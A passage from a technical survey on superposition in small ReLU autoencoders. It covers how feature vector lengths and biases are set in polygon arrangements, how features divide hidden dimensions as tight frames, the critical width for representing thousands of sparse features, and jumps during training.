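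In the pentagon, the longer vectors make up for the bias. With vectors of length 1 and a bias of −0.206, a feature's own output at x = 1 is 0.794 and each neighbour's is 0.103. Multiplying all the gains and biases by 1.370 raises these outputs to 1.088 and 0.141. The outputs still switch on at the same values of x, because those thresholds depend only on the ratio of bias to gain. The gain itself sets how strongly the network reproduces inputs above the thresholds. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use this rescaling in their hand-built example.

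With a bias of −0.282, a gain of 1.282 would make the output exact at x = 1 but too low for smaller inputs. The solved gain is larger, at 1.370, which makes the output somewhat too high at the top of the range but reduces the errors in the middle.

In the hexagon, neighbours are only 60 degrees apart, and their overlap is half the gain. With a gain of 1, a ratio of 0.354 between bias and gain would reduce a feature's own output at x = 1 to 0.646. A gain of 1.744 raises it to 1.126. The neighbours' outputs become positive at x = 0.709 and reach 0.254 at x = 1. The network loses every value below 0.354, more than a third of the range, and lengthening the vectors cannot restore them. Cowsik and colleagues describe a similar use of gain and bias in networks with very many features, where the loss would otherwise come mainly from the outputs of absent features.

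### How many features get a vector

If there are more features than the polygon has sides, the extra features are left over. Chen, Lau and colleagues prove that if a polygon is a critical point on its own, it remains one, with the same length and bias, however many features are left over. The values in the table therefore do not depend on c.

A leftover feature with a vector of length zero adds 1 to H if its bias is negative. If its bias is 1/(2c), the feature's average value, it adds 1 − 3/(4c), which is 0.875 when c is 6. Outputting the average therefore lowers H only slightly, and the reduction shrinks as the number of features grows.

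In the table, going from a pentagon to a hexagon adds 0.630 to H, and the seventh side adds 0.881. Both are less than the increase from leaving a feature out. The eighth side adds 1.024, which is more than leaving a feature out ever adds. With eight features, a heptagon and one left-out feature with a positive bias have an H of 2.655, against 2.773 for the octagon. The network can therefore do better by dropping one of eight identical features than by treating them all alike. The octagon is still a local minimum, so training could end there. Guo and colleagues also find a split between represented and unrepresented features when there are thousands of identical ones.

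A leftover vector with a positive bias does not necessarily grow. Suppose a pentagon has a sixth feature with bias 1/12, and the sixth feature's vector is given a small length s. The sixth output then responds to its own feature, which lowers H by about 1.75s², and to the other five, which raises H by about 3.42s². The vector therefore shrinks back to zero. Chen, Lau and colleagues confirm that this arrangement is a local minimum when all the weights and biases can change together.

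### Leftover vectors whose length is free

A leftover feature with a negative bias need not have a vector of length zero. The loss stays the same as long as the vector doesn't switch on any output, which requires three things:

- its squared length is at most |b′|, where b′ is the leftover feature's bias, so that the feature does not switch on its own output
- its overlap with every polygon vector is at most |b′|, so that no other feature switches on its output
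- the same overlaps are at most |b|, where b is the bias of the polygon's outputs, so that the leftover feature switches on none of them.

For a pentagon with a strongly negative b′, the third condition limits the leftover vector's length to 0.24 if it points at one of the five vectors, and to 0.30 if it points midway between two. In the hexagon, where the bias is more negative, these limits rise to 0.47 and 0.54. Chen, Lau and colleagues give a looser bound for the pentagon, the square root of the smaller of |b| and |b′|, which allows lengths up to 0.53. This bound is too loose, because a leftover vector of length 0.5 pointing at one of the five has an overlap of 0.585 with that vector and switches on the corresponding output. With several leftover features, the overlaps among their vectors must also stay below the thresholds.

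In the square, the four biases are zero, so even a small positive overlap would switch on an output. Every direction in the plane is less than 90 degrees from at least one of the four vectors, so a leftover vector must have length exactly zero. The exception is a square in which strongly negative biases keep two adjacent outputs switched off. A short leftover vector then changes nothing if it lies in a particular quarter of the plane.

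Chen, Lau and colleagues also found such vectors in an experiment with six features, in which they drew weights and biases at random, favouring those that fitted a set of 1,000 inputs well. Most draws were hexagons, but some were pentagons, and some of the pentagons had a sixth vector with a clearly non-zero length and a strongly negative bias. The loss doesn't depend on the exact length of these vectors, so in a trained network their length depends on where they started and on anything else that acts on the weights, such as weight decay. A vector of length 0.2 may therefore belong to a feature that the network doesn't represent, and it may not be growing.

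### Where the solution stops applying

The solution leaves out inputs with two active features, and the pentagon produces large errors on some of them. Suppose its features are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, and features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength. Their vectors are 144 degrees apart and nearly cancel, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives interference from both, so its output is 0.564 even though it is absent. Such pairs are rare when features are very sparse, but at moderate sparsity they could change the best lengths and biases.

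The lengths also depend on the range of values a feature takes. If an active feature always had the value 1, a pentagon with a gain of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447 would make no errors, because the active feature's output would be 1 and its neighbours' outputs would be 0. Any other polygon can also avoid errors if its vectors are long enough. The errors in the table therefore arise because the model has to reproduce a continuous range of values. Unequal importance or frequency would break the symmetry that gives every vector the same length.

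For polygons with more than eight sides, Chen, Lau and colleagues conjecture that critical points exist when the number of sides is a multiple of 4. Plots of their two equations showed solutions for every multiple of 4 up to 204. With twelve sides, one solution has a length of 1.033 and a bias of −0.467, so vectors don't keep getting longer as the polygon gains sides. The researchers also list a second solution, with a length of 1.250 and a bias of −0.855, but it isn't valid because the equations include interference from second neighbours, which this bias would block.

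They also conjecture that no other polygon with more than eight sides is a critical point, having found no solution with up to 203 sides. But their search required that every vector less than 90 degrees away can switch an output on. With nine sides, the second neighbours are 80 degrees away, and a strongly negative bias can filter them out. The formula for h then applies unchanged and gives a critical point with length about 1.62 and bias about −1.54. The conjecture can therefore hold only for polygons that meet the search condition. This nine-sided polygon has an H of about 3.87, higher than the 3.58 of a heptagon with two leftover features at their average values.

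## How features that share dimensions divide them

The five features of a regular pentagon share two dimensions equally because their vectors are the same length. When vectors differ in length, the longer ones usually take up more of the space. In a network that uses its hidden space fully, features that share the same dimensions divide them in exact proportion to their squared lengths.

### A feature's share of a dimension

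The share of feature i is

D_i = s_i⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity feature dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the same formula and call it capacity.

If w_i is at right angles to every other feature vector, the sum is just s_i⁴ and D_i is 1, so the feature has a whole dimension to itself. Any overlap, positive or negative, makes the sum larger and D_i smaller. The formula is undefined for a vector of length zero, and Scherlis and colleagues set D_i to 0 in that case.

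Two opposed vectors in one dimension, with lengths 1 and ½, have an overlap of −½, so D_1 = 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8 and D_2 = (1/16)/(1/16 + ¼) = 0.2. The first vector has four times the squared length of the second and four times the share. Doubling both lengths would not change either share.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share D_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and output i before the bias and ReLU. For two opposed vectors of equal length, D_i is ½.

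### Dividing a fixed budget

The shares of all features add up to at most m, the number of hidden dimensions, so Scherlis and colleagues treat dimensions as a budget. They assume that a larger share for one feature never raises the loss and that every division of the budget is possible. At the lowest loss, the network then uses the whole budget, and a small increase in share would lower the loss equally for every feature whose share is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, moving some share from one of these features to another would lower the loss further. An increase could lower the loss more for a feature that already has a full dimension, but that feature can't take any more. For a feature with no share, an increase would lower the loss less.

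Features share dimensions only if each increase in a feature's share helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more than the last, the best division gives some features a whole dimension and the rest nothing.

To calculate the shares, Scherlis and colleagues used a model that is easier to solve than the ReLU network. The target is a single number, Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the model's output is xᵀWᵀWx + b. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

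L = (k − 1) Σ_i (s_i² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i s_i⁴ (1/D_i − 1)

Here k is the average of x_i⁴, which is larger for sparser features. If an active feature is uniform on an interval centred on zero, k = 9/(5p). The first sum pulls each squared length towards v_i, and the second penalizes interference. As k grows, the second sum matters less relative to the first.

A small increase in D_i lowers this loss at the rate 2s_i⁴/D_i². The rate must be the same for all features that share dimensions, so the ratio s_i²/D_i must be the same too. Call this common ratio λ. For k above 3, the solution is

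s_i² = λD_i and D_i = [(k − 1)v_i/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

The shares must add up to m, which determines λ. A feature with v_i above λ gets a full dimension and a squared length of v_i, while one with v_i below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing. If k is below 3, which for these uniform features means p is above 0.6, features don't share dimensions, and the m most important features get one each.

For example, when six features with p = 0.1 and importance 1 share three dimensions, each gets half a dimension. If the importance of one feature drops to 0.5, its share falls to 0.21 of a dimension and the other five rise to 0.56 each. The less important feature's vector then has length 0.59, and the others have length 0.96. The feature loses its vector if its importance is below 0.18, and gets a dimension to itself if its importance is above 2.1.

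All the features in this solution are equally sparse, so it doesn't show how a network divides dimensions between common and rare features. The ReLU network behaves less smoothly than the quadratic model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both models on six features, a feature's share in the ReLU network stayed near ½ over a wide range of importance and sparsity, presumably because the feature was in an opposed pair. With three hidden dimensions, some features remained in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest, unlike in the quadratic model. The numbers above don't apply to the ReLU network, but the relation s_i² = λD_i can hold there too.

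### The frame operator

Ivanov and colleagues derive this relation from the geometry of the vectors, without solving for the minimum of a loss. They start from the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ

The matrix F has m rows and m columns. For any unit vector v in the hidden space, vᵀFv is the sum of the squared components of all feature vectors along v, so it measures how heavily the network uses that direction. Renumbering the features rearranges the Gram matrix but leaves F unchanged. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

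An eigenvector of F is a vector that F multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue, without turning it. The eigenvectors that have the same eigenvalue make up an eigenspace, and different eigenspaces are at right angles to each other. In terms of F, the share becomes

D_i = s_i² / q_i, with q_i = w_iᵀFw_i / s_i²

q_i measures how heavily the network uses the direction of w_i. It is also a weighted average of the eigenvalues of F, where the weight of each eigenvalue is the fraction of the squared length of w_i that lies in its eigenspace. If w_i lies entirely in one eigenspace, q_i is that eigenvalue.

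### Why a full budget sorts features into groups

Suppose first that the feature vectors span the hidden space, so that F has an inverse. Ivanov and colleagues compare D_i with the leverage score ℓ_i = w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i. The leverage scores add up to m, because their sum is the trace of F⁻¹F, which is the m-by-m identity matrix.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (a · b)² is at most (a · a)(b · b), with equality only if a and b are parallel. Take a = F^(1/2) w_i and b = F^(−1/2) w_i, where F^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is F. Their inner product is s_i², so

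s_i⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i)

Dividing by w_iᵀFw_i gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i, and summing over all features gives Σ_i D_i ≤ m. If the vectors don't span the space, the same argument with a pseudoinverse bounds the sum by the rank of W.

If the sum reaches the limit, no feature can fall short of its leverage score, so a and b are parallel for every feature. This means F^(1/2) w_i = λF^(−1/2) w_i for some number λ. Multiplying both sides by F^(1/2) gives Fw_i = λw_i. Every feature vector then lies in a single eigenspace, and

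D_i = s_i² / λ

The features thus fall into groups, one for each eigenvalue, and vectors from different groups are orthogonal. Within a group, the vectors' squared components along any direction in the group's subspace add up to its eigenvalue λ. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the three colour vectors at 120 degrees as an example. If a group occupies d dimensions, the squared lengths of its vectors add up to λd.

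Scherlis and colleagues had already proved in a different way that a full budget forces this structure. They also showed that any set of shares between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is possible. For example, three vectors in a plane with squared lengths 1, 1 and ½ form a tight frame with λ = 1.25 if the two longer ones are 104 degrees apart and each is 128 degrees from the short one. Their shares are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. If a vector's squared length rises to λ, its share reaches 1 and it is at right angles to the rest of its group. Its length can then change without affecting any share.

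The formula is easy to check on regular arrangements. With vectors of length 1, λ is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared inner products for one vector | λ | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 | 5/2 | 2/5 |

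At the length found in the last section, the pentagon's gain is 1.370 and its λ is 3.42, but D_i is still 2/5.

The lengths of feature vectors indicate their shares of the dimensions only within a group. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with three vectors that form a triangle in a plane and two opposite vectors on the line perpendicular to that plane. All five have length 1, but each vector in the triangle has 2/3 of a dimension and each vector in the pair has 1/2. The shares add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

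### Do trained networks use the whole budget?

Ivanov and colleagues tested this in 3,200 training runs of the ReLU network, each with 1,024 equally important features. They did two runs for each combination of 32 values of m, from 16 to 512, and 50 levels of sparsity, from features that are always active to features that are zero 99% of the time. The shares always added up to approximately m, though slightly less than m when features were very sparse. W had full rank at every sparsity, so no dimensions were unused, and the shortfall came from vectors that were spread over several eigenspaces.

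They also plotted D_i against s_i² within each group and compared the slope with 1/λ. Since D_i = s_i²/q_i holds for any matrix, the comparison tests whether q_i is the same for all features in the group. The fit was closest for dense features and looser for sparse ones, whose vectors were more spread out over the eigenspaces. They found the same kind of linear relation in a further experiment with 256 dimensions and features of different sparsities.

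A sum near m is limited evidence for separate groups, because other arrangements can also produce one. If every vector had half its squared length in an eigenspace with λ = 3/2 and half in one with λ = 2, each D_i would be only 2% below its leverage score, so the sum would be 98% of m. If 1,024 vectors of equal length point in random directions, the sum is about 15.8 when m is 16, but only about 342 when m is 512. The result is therefore more informative for the wider networks, and the direct measurements of how far each vector spreads are better evidence than the sum.

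For sparse features, Ivanov and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the total leverage can belong to vectors that don't fit the pattern. If the sum of the D_i is 2% below m, features whose D_i is at least 20% below their leverage score account for at most 10% of the total leverage. But a short vector usually has a small leverage score, so the limit still allows many short vectors to deviate from the pattern.

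### What sets the scale of a group

The relation D_i = s_i²/λ explains the relative lengths of feature vectors at the end of training. If one feature has twice the share of another in its group, its vector is √2 times as long. The relation doesn't explain why the first feature got the larger share. It also doesn't determine λ, because multiplying the length of every vector in a group by c multiplies λ by c² and leaves the shares unchanged.

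The loss determines λ. In a network without a ReLU, whose features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best Gram matrix has only 0 and 1 as eigenvalues, so λ is 1 and each feature's gain equals its share. This is why the gain of the opposed pair was ½ without a ReLU. With a ReLU and sparse features, the pair's gain is close to 1 and λ is close to 2, but the share is still ½.

The share can't reflect this difference because it counts negative overlaps as interference, even where the ReLU removes them. In the pentagon, 87% of the squared overlap comes from vectors 144 degrees apart, whose overlap causes no error when only one feature is active. The share also ignores the bias. In the square arrangement from the last section, a vector of length 1 has a share of ½ even if a strongly negative bias keeps its output at zero. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that capacity describes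 the encoder's geometry, not how accurately a decoder recovers the features.

Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the need to adjust lengths may explain why the ReLU network forms many small groups, while their quadratic model puts all the features that share dimensions into one large group. In a single group, the shares fix every length up to one common factor. Small groups can each have their own factor, but the shares within each group must then add up to a whole number. This is an interpretation, which they don't derive from the ReLU loss.

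### Why the groups might last

The theorem about full budgets applies to a fixed set of weights, regardless of how training reached them. To explain why such groups persist, Ivanov and colleagues study the gradient flow of the Gram matrix M. They show that the eigenspaces of M stop rotating if the matrix Φ, which drives the flow, commutes with the projections onto them. Symmetric arrangements such as regular polygons meet this condition. The proof does not cover all tight frames; for example, it does not cover the uneven triangle above.

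This result is much weaker than the static theorem. The eigenvalues can change while the eigenspaces stay fixed, so the vectors can still grow or shrink. For instance, a regular pentagon with vectors of length 0.1 and zero biases meets the condition, but its vectors are far from their final length.

An arrangement can also meet the condition without being able to recover from a small disturbance. Suppose that four features share a plane, with two vectors pointing right and two pointing up, that all biases are zero, and that only one feature is active at a time. The flow stops at a gain of ½. Each share is ½, the budget is full, and Φ commutes with M, but the error is as large as if the network had left out two of the four features. If one of the vectors pointing right turns slightly downwards, its overlap with the other one shrinks and its overlap with the two pointing up becomes negative,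 so the loss falls. The square from the last section has the same four shares and no error.

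## Which features get a vector when there are thousands

When a network has only a few features, the overlap between each pair of vectors matters, and the vectors together form definite shapes. With thousands of features and dozens active at once, every output receives small contributions from many other features. The overall size of these contributions then matters more than the exact arrangement of the vectors, and a few averages are enough to predict the vectors' lengths.

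### Identical features split into two groups

Guo and colleagues trained the tied network with n = 10,000 equally important features. Each feature is active with probability 0.005, so an input has 50 active features on average. Active values are uniform between 0 and 2. All vectors started at length 1 in random directions, and all biases started at 0. Training took 30,000 steps of Adam, with 10,000 new inputs per step and no weight decay. Continuing to 50,000 steps didn't change the results, and ten random seeds gave almost the same loss and number of represented features.

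In narrow networks, the lengths ended up in two groups, one near zero and one of order 1. Lengths within each group were nearly equal, and the biases split in the same way. In wide networks, all the lengths were nearly equal and formed a single group. Guo and colleagues call these two outcomes partial and full representation. The critical width m* is the smallest width at which the lengths form a single group.

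All the features are alike and all the vectors start at length 1, so only the random starting directions and the random batches can determine which features lose their vectors. No weight penalty acts on those vectors, so the reconstruction loss alone shrinks them to almost zero.

To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σ_i s_i²)² / Σ_i s_i⁴

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. This count rose continuously with width until it reached n, and it was always above m, so even the networks that left features out used superposition. This is because storing features this sparse as opposed pairs is better than leaving some out, as in the example with two features in one dimension.

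The unrepresented features usually ended with negative biases instead of the best value, 0.005, because a bias has no gradient while its output is zero. This adds only 0.000025 per feature to the loss, compared with about 0.0066 for leaving the feature out.

### Interference as noise

To explain the split, Guo and colleagues assume that r features share one length s and one bias b, and that all other vectors are exactly zero. Write g = s² for the gain and c_ij for the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The output of a represented feature is then

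x′_i = ReLU( g(x_i + η_i) + b ), with η_i = Σ_{j≠i} c_ij x_j

where the sum covers the represented features. Since η_i adds up many small terms, they treat it as Gaussian noise that is independent of x_i. They set its mean to zero, because the bias can cancel any other mean.

The variance of the noise depends on the average squared cosine, which can't fall below a limit called the Welch bound. To derive it, scale the r vectors to length 1. Their Gram matrix has r ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to r, and at most m of them are non-zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. It is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, which gives m(r/m)² = r²/m. Subtracting the r diagonal entries and dividing by the r(r − 1) others gives

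average of c_ij² ≥ (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

When r is much larger than m, the limit is about 1/m. Tight frames reach it, and Guo and colleagues assume that trained vectors come close. An active value has a mean square of 4/3, and on average rp represented features are active, so

variance of η = (4/3) rp (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Shortening all the vectors together doesn't make a feature easier to distinguish from the noise, because the gain multiplies the signal and the noise alike. A feature becomes easier to distinguish only if the hidden space is wider or the network represents fewer features, so a crowded network does better to drop some features than to shorten every vector.

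What remains is to find the best length and bias for a given r. With θ = −b/g, the output is g ReLU(x_i + η_i − θ), so θ is the level that signal and noise together must exceed. For each θ, a linear regression gives the best gain. The table shows the resulting solutions for full representation if every input has exactly 50 active features:

| Width m | Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold θ | Gain | Length | Bias | Error, relative to dropping the feature |
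|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.43 | 1.08 | 1.60 | 1.27 | −1.73 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 1.22 | −0.91 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.15 | −0.53 | 7% |

The threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise at each width. It has to be this high because there are 199 absent features for every active one, so even rare false outputs add up. As in the pentagon, longer vectors partly make up for the negative bias. At a width of 350, the threshold is above the middle of the range from 0 to 2, so the network loses many of the weaker values even for features that count as represented. As the network gets wider, the noise decreases, the bias moves towards 0, and the length approaches 1.

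Guo and colleagues checked the approximation with a variant of the network in which all vectors must have the same length. Its average squared cosine reached the Welch bound. The variant's vector length, bias and loss were very close to those of the ordinary network at widths of 350 and above. The noise was less Gaussian in wider networks, where large positive values were rarer than in the approximation. Fewer false outputs therefore pass the threshold, so the approximation slightly overestimates the loss.

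### Dropping a feature or tolerating interference

If the noise is small and features are very sparse, the critical width has a simple formula. An absent feature produces a false output only if the noise exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is β standard deviations of the noise, the chance of a false output falls roughly as e^(−β²/2). Absent features outnumber active ones by about 1/p to 1, so this chance has to be of order p, which gives β ≈ √(2 ln(1/p)).

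The threshold also lowers the outputs of active features. For values between 0 and 2, the best gain is about 1 + ¾|b|, and an average squared error of b²/4 remains. The gain can't remove this error, because it raises each output in proportion to its value while the bias lowers all of them equally. Since |b| is about β standard deviations and the noise variance is about (4/3)pr/m, the error per represented feature is

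(2/3) p² (r/m) ln(1/p)

A dropped feature costs about (4/3)p, whatever the width. The total loss, before division by n, is therefore

r × (2/3) p² (r/m) ln(1/p) + (n − r) × (4/3) p

The first term grows as r², because each new vector adds noise to every other output. The total is lowest at

r = m / (p ln(1/p))

or at r = n if this number is larger than n. Setting r = n gives the critical width. With E = np for the average number of active features,

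m* = E ln(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this width is 50 × 5.3, or about 265. At half that width, a feature's own error would already equal the loss from dropping it. The other factor of 2 comes from the error its vector adds to other outputs.

The constant in this formula isn't reliable, because the noise is not small at the critical width. The formula for β gives a threshold of about 1.6 there, even though no feature exceeds 2. Finding the best length and bias numerically, as in the table, gives a critical width of about 340. This fits the trained networks better, since Guo and colleagues show them in the full phase from a width of 350. The general version of the formula predicts that m* rises with the variance of the active values, but in their experiments it fell. The dependence on E is better supported. When they trained networks with different values of E and divided the widths by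 E ln(n/E), the transitions lined up.

Below the critical width, the same numerical solution gives about 29 represented features per dimension. At a width of 100, about 2,900 features would have vectors, and the loss would be about 14% lower than if the network dropped every feature. Giving all 10,000 features equal vectors would make it only about 5% lower. In the trained networks, however, the number of represented features per dimension peaked around the transition. One likely reason is that when few features have vectors, the number active at once varies more from input to input, and so does the noise. In separate experiments, Guo and colleagues found that more variation in the number of active features raises the critical width.

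Well below the transition at m*, dropped features account for most of the loss, so it is proportional to E and depends little on width. Well above m*, interference accounts for most of the loss, which is roughly proportional to E²/m.

### Common and rare features

Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which the firing probability of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−ε). With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most common feature fires about five times as often as the average one. When the network is too narrow for all the features, common ones are more likely to have vectors. Dropping a feature increases the loss in proportion to how often it fires, but keeping a rare feature still causes false outputs when it is absent, which is nearly always. Unequal frequencies therefore raise the critical width, although they lower the total loss.

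Among the represented features, however, the more common ones have shorter vectors and less negative biases. The explanation starts with how much of the hidden space each feature has to itself. Guo and colleagues measure this with the leverage score from the last section, but they first scale every represented vector to length 1, so that the score h_i depends only on directions. The scores still add up to m, and

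Σ_{j≠i} c_ij² ≈ 1/h_i − 1

With 10,000 represented features in 1,000 dimensions, the average score is 0.1, and a feature with that score has a sum of squared cosines of 9. A feature with a score of 0.2 has a sum of 4, so its noise variance is less than half as large. The formula matched the measured overlaps of all the features in a trained network of this size.

Noise in an active feature's output causes an error each time the feature fires, so reducing this noise helps most for features that fire often. Training gives these features more room. They then need a lower threshold, so their bias is less negative and their vectors need less extra length to compensate.

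Common features would have lower thresholds than rare ones even if all features had the same noise, because a threshold distorts a feature's value whenever the feature is active. In the small-noise approximation, the best threshold is about 2.4 standard deviations for a feature with p = 0.005 and about 1.9 for one with p = 0.025. A long vector for a common feature also disturbs other outputs more often, which is another reason to keep it short.

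This result doesn't contradict the rule from the last section that D_i = s_i²/λ, because that rule can only be used to compare features with the same λ. Common features can have short vectors and still have a high D_i if they lie in directions that the network uses less, where λ is smaller.

Guo and colleagues predicted these trends by expanding the loss around the solution for equal frequencies. They got the signs right at every width they tested but overestimated the changes in length and bias. The expansion assumes that all frequencies are close to the average, which isn't true when one feature fires five times as often. The two groups disappear if frequencies are very unequal. With ε = 2 and one active feature on average, length varied continuously from common to rare features, even in narrow networks. The transition was clear only for ε up to about 1.

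### A solution in which every feature has the same gain

Cowsik and colleagues had earlier solved a similar network by assuming that training treats all identical features alike. Their encoder and decoder have separate weights, so their solution gives gains instead of lengths. Every feature has the same gain a and bias b, and interference is Gaussian with the smallest variance the width allows. In one trained network with 512 features, p = 0.045 and active values between 0 and 1, the gains were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01.

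To test whether anything else about the weights matters, they built a matrix by hand, taking its entries from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. The constructed matrix has equal gains and the smallest possible interference, but its off-diagonal entries form a regular pattern, unlike those of a trained network. With the best a and b, its loss was essentially the same as that of trained networks. This is good evidence that in large networks, the loss depends on the average size of the overlaps and not on their exact pattern.

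The two theories agree about the loss when the network is very narrow or very wide. If m/n is much smaller than p, the loss of Cowsik and colleagues' solution is about the same as when all features are dropped. If m/n is much larger than p, the loss is of order p²n/m, apart from logarithmic factors. But in Cowsik and colleagues' solution, all the gains shrink towards zero together as the network gets narrower, whereas Guo and colleagues find that some features keep long vectors and others lose theirs. The calculation for a width of 100 suggests that equal gains are not optimal at that width.

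Cowsik and colleagues observed that gains varied widely between features in small networks with low p and low m/n. They suggested that interference differs more between outputs when there are few features, and the variation generally shrank as they added features. Some of this variation could instead have come from a split into represented and unrepresented features. However, at a fixed p, the critical ratio m*/n is about p ln(1/p) regardless of n, so a split should persist in larger networks. The two studies also differ in whether the encoder and decoder share weights, and neither compares the two designs under the same conditions. It is therefore unclear why one found uniform gains where the other would predict two groups.

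### How wide a layer has to be for a fixed set of vectors

A related line of work takes the feature vectors as given and asks when a network can tell which features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study inputs that are only 0 or 1, and they require an output to be positive exactly when its feature is active. For features that fire independently, they use the bias

b_i = −½ s_i² − p Σ_{j≠i} w_i · w_j

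The second term cancels the average interference. The first places the threshold halfway between the outputs of an absent and an active feature. All outputs are then correct with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) × ( α / (8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6 )

Here α is the smallest squared length, μ is the largest overlap in absolute value, ‖W‖² is the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ, and ε is a probability of failure, not the exponent used above. If the vectors have length 1 and form a tight frame with small overlaps, the number of active features can be of order m/ln n. This matches Guo and colleagues' critical width except for the form of the logarithm.

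The theorem allows vectors of different lengths, but its guarantee is limited by the shortest one. If any vector has length zero, α is zero and the guarantee fails. The theorem therefore applies only when every feature has a nonzero vector, and it can't predict which features a network will drop.

The constants are also much larger than in Guo and colleagues' result. With n = 10,000, 50 active features on average and a 90% chance of getting every output right, the condition requires at least 4,900 dimensions, even if μ is negligible. This is more than 340 partly because the theorem requires all 10,000 outputs to be correct at once. A network that minimises average squared error gains from representing a feature even if it often gets the value wrong.

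Another part of the difference comes from the bias, as a later result suggests. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study random vectors with lengths close to 1 and inputs with exactly k active features. Their main subject is computing logical functions of several features, but their formula also covers the simpler task of reading one feature at a time. To leading order, a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 requires a width of 8k ln(n − k), which is about 3,700 for k = 50 and n = 10,000. The best common threshold lowers this to

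k ( √(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)) )²

or about 2,500. That threshold is about 0.61 and not 0.5, because there are many more absent features that could produce a false output than active ones that the network could miss.

Correct outputs are much harder to guarantee for every possible combination of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a suitable bias for up to k active features exists exactly when, for each feature i, the k largest positive overlaps plus the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative overlaps total less than s_i². Positive overlaps could turn on an absent feature's output, and negative overlaps could turn off an active feature's.

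For their earlier example, with overlaps of 1/7 or −1/7, the condition is (2k − 1)/7 < 1. This guarantees correct outputs only for up to three active features, although the network in that example identified all six. In general, the number of active features for which every combination works grows only as about √m when the vectors have equal overlaps. The same is true of random vectors, apart from a logarithmic factor. In theory, the best decoders can handle many more active features. Shi and colleagues note that searching for the sparsest matching input can succeed with a width proportional to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

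### Two groups without any bias

In the networks discussed so far, a negative bias filters out interference. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies tied networks that have no bias and use an odd power, such as z³, instead of the ReLU. Inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative. The power shrinks small outputs much more than large ones. For example, cubing reduces an interference of 0.3 to 0.027 but leaves an output of 1 unchanged.

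The baseline is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Without superposition, the best network improves on this loss by an amount of order pm. With the power q and very sparse features, superposition raises the improvement to order pm^q. The proof uses a network in which k features have vectors of the same length and all others have vectors of length zero. The nonzero vectors are built using finite fields, which keeps every overlap between them below a constant times 1/√m.

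The number of features represented, k, depends on sparsity. The construction represents m^q features if p is at most m^(−q), and about m p^(1/q − 1) if p is larger. With cubing (q = 3) and 10 dimensions, this gives 1,000 features at p = 0.001 but only about 215 at p = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The length the vectors share depends on the distribution of active values. For very sparse features with values uniform between −1 and 1, cubing gives a best gain of 1.4^(1/3) ≈ 1.12, or a length of about 1.06. Cubing makes most outputs too small, and the extra length partly corrects this.

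The construction shows that a division into equally long vectors and zero vectors can work well without biases. It doesn't show that this division is optimal, because there is a gap between the proven upper and lower bounds for features of intermediate sparsity. It also doesn't show that training would produce it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent would find such a highly structured set of vectors, and leave open what it finds instead.

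## Training runs: growth, plateaus and jumps

Gradient flow predicts smooth growth for a feature vector that is alone in the hidden space. When many features share the space, a vector can grow only where the others leave room, and the loss often stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Researchers have mostly tracked the loss or each feature's share of a dimension through these changes, and have less often plotted the lengths themselves.

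### Jumps in dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues tracked the feature dimensionality D_i of every feature through one training run. The network had many features, all equally important and equally sparse. By the end of training, they had all formed opposed pairs, in which each feature has half a dimension. Some features jumped between levels of dimensionality and swapped places along the way, rather than drifting smoothly towards ½. The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

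The plot does not show how the lengths changed, because the shares stay the same if all vectors grow by the same factor. A feature's share can also change while its own vector stays the same. For example, if a vector of length 1 has no overlaps and a second vector grows to length 1 in the opposite direction, the first one's share falls from 1 to ½. A jump in D_i can therefore come from a change in the feature's own length, a rotation, or the growth of another feature's vector.

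In a second run, Elhage and colleagues could plot the lengths and angles of all six feature vectors together, because the network had only three hidden dimensions. The features formed two sets of three, and those in a set always fired together. Training went through distinct stages, each with a different geometric change and a corresponding part of the loss curve. The network first learned roughly what a linear network would learn. The vectors in each set then split apart, and by the end of the run the six vectors formed an octahedron, in which each vector is opposite one from the other set and at right angles to the remaining four. Other runs reached the octahedron in different ways.

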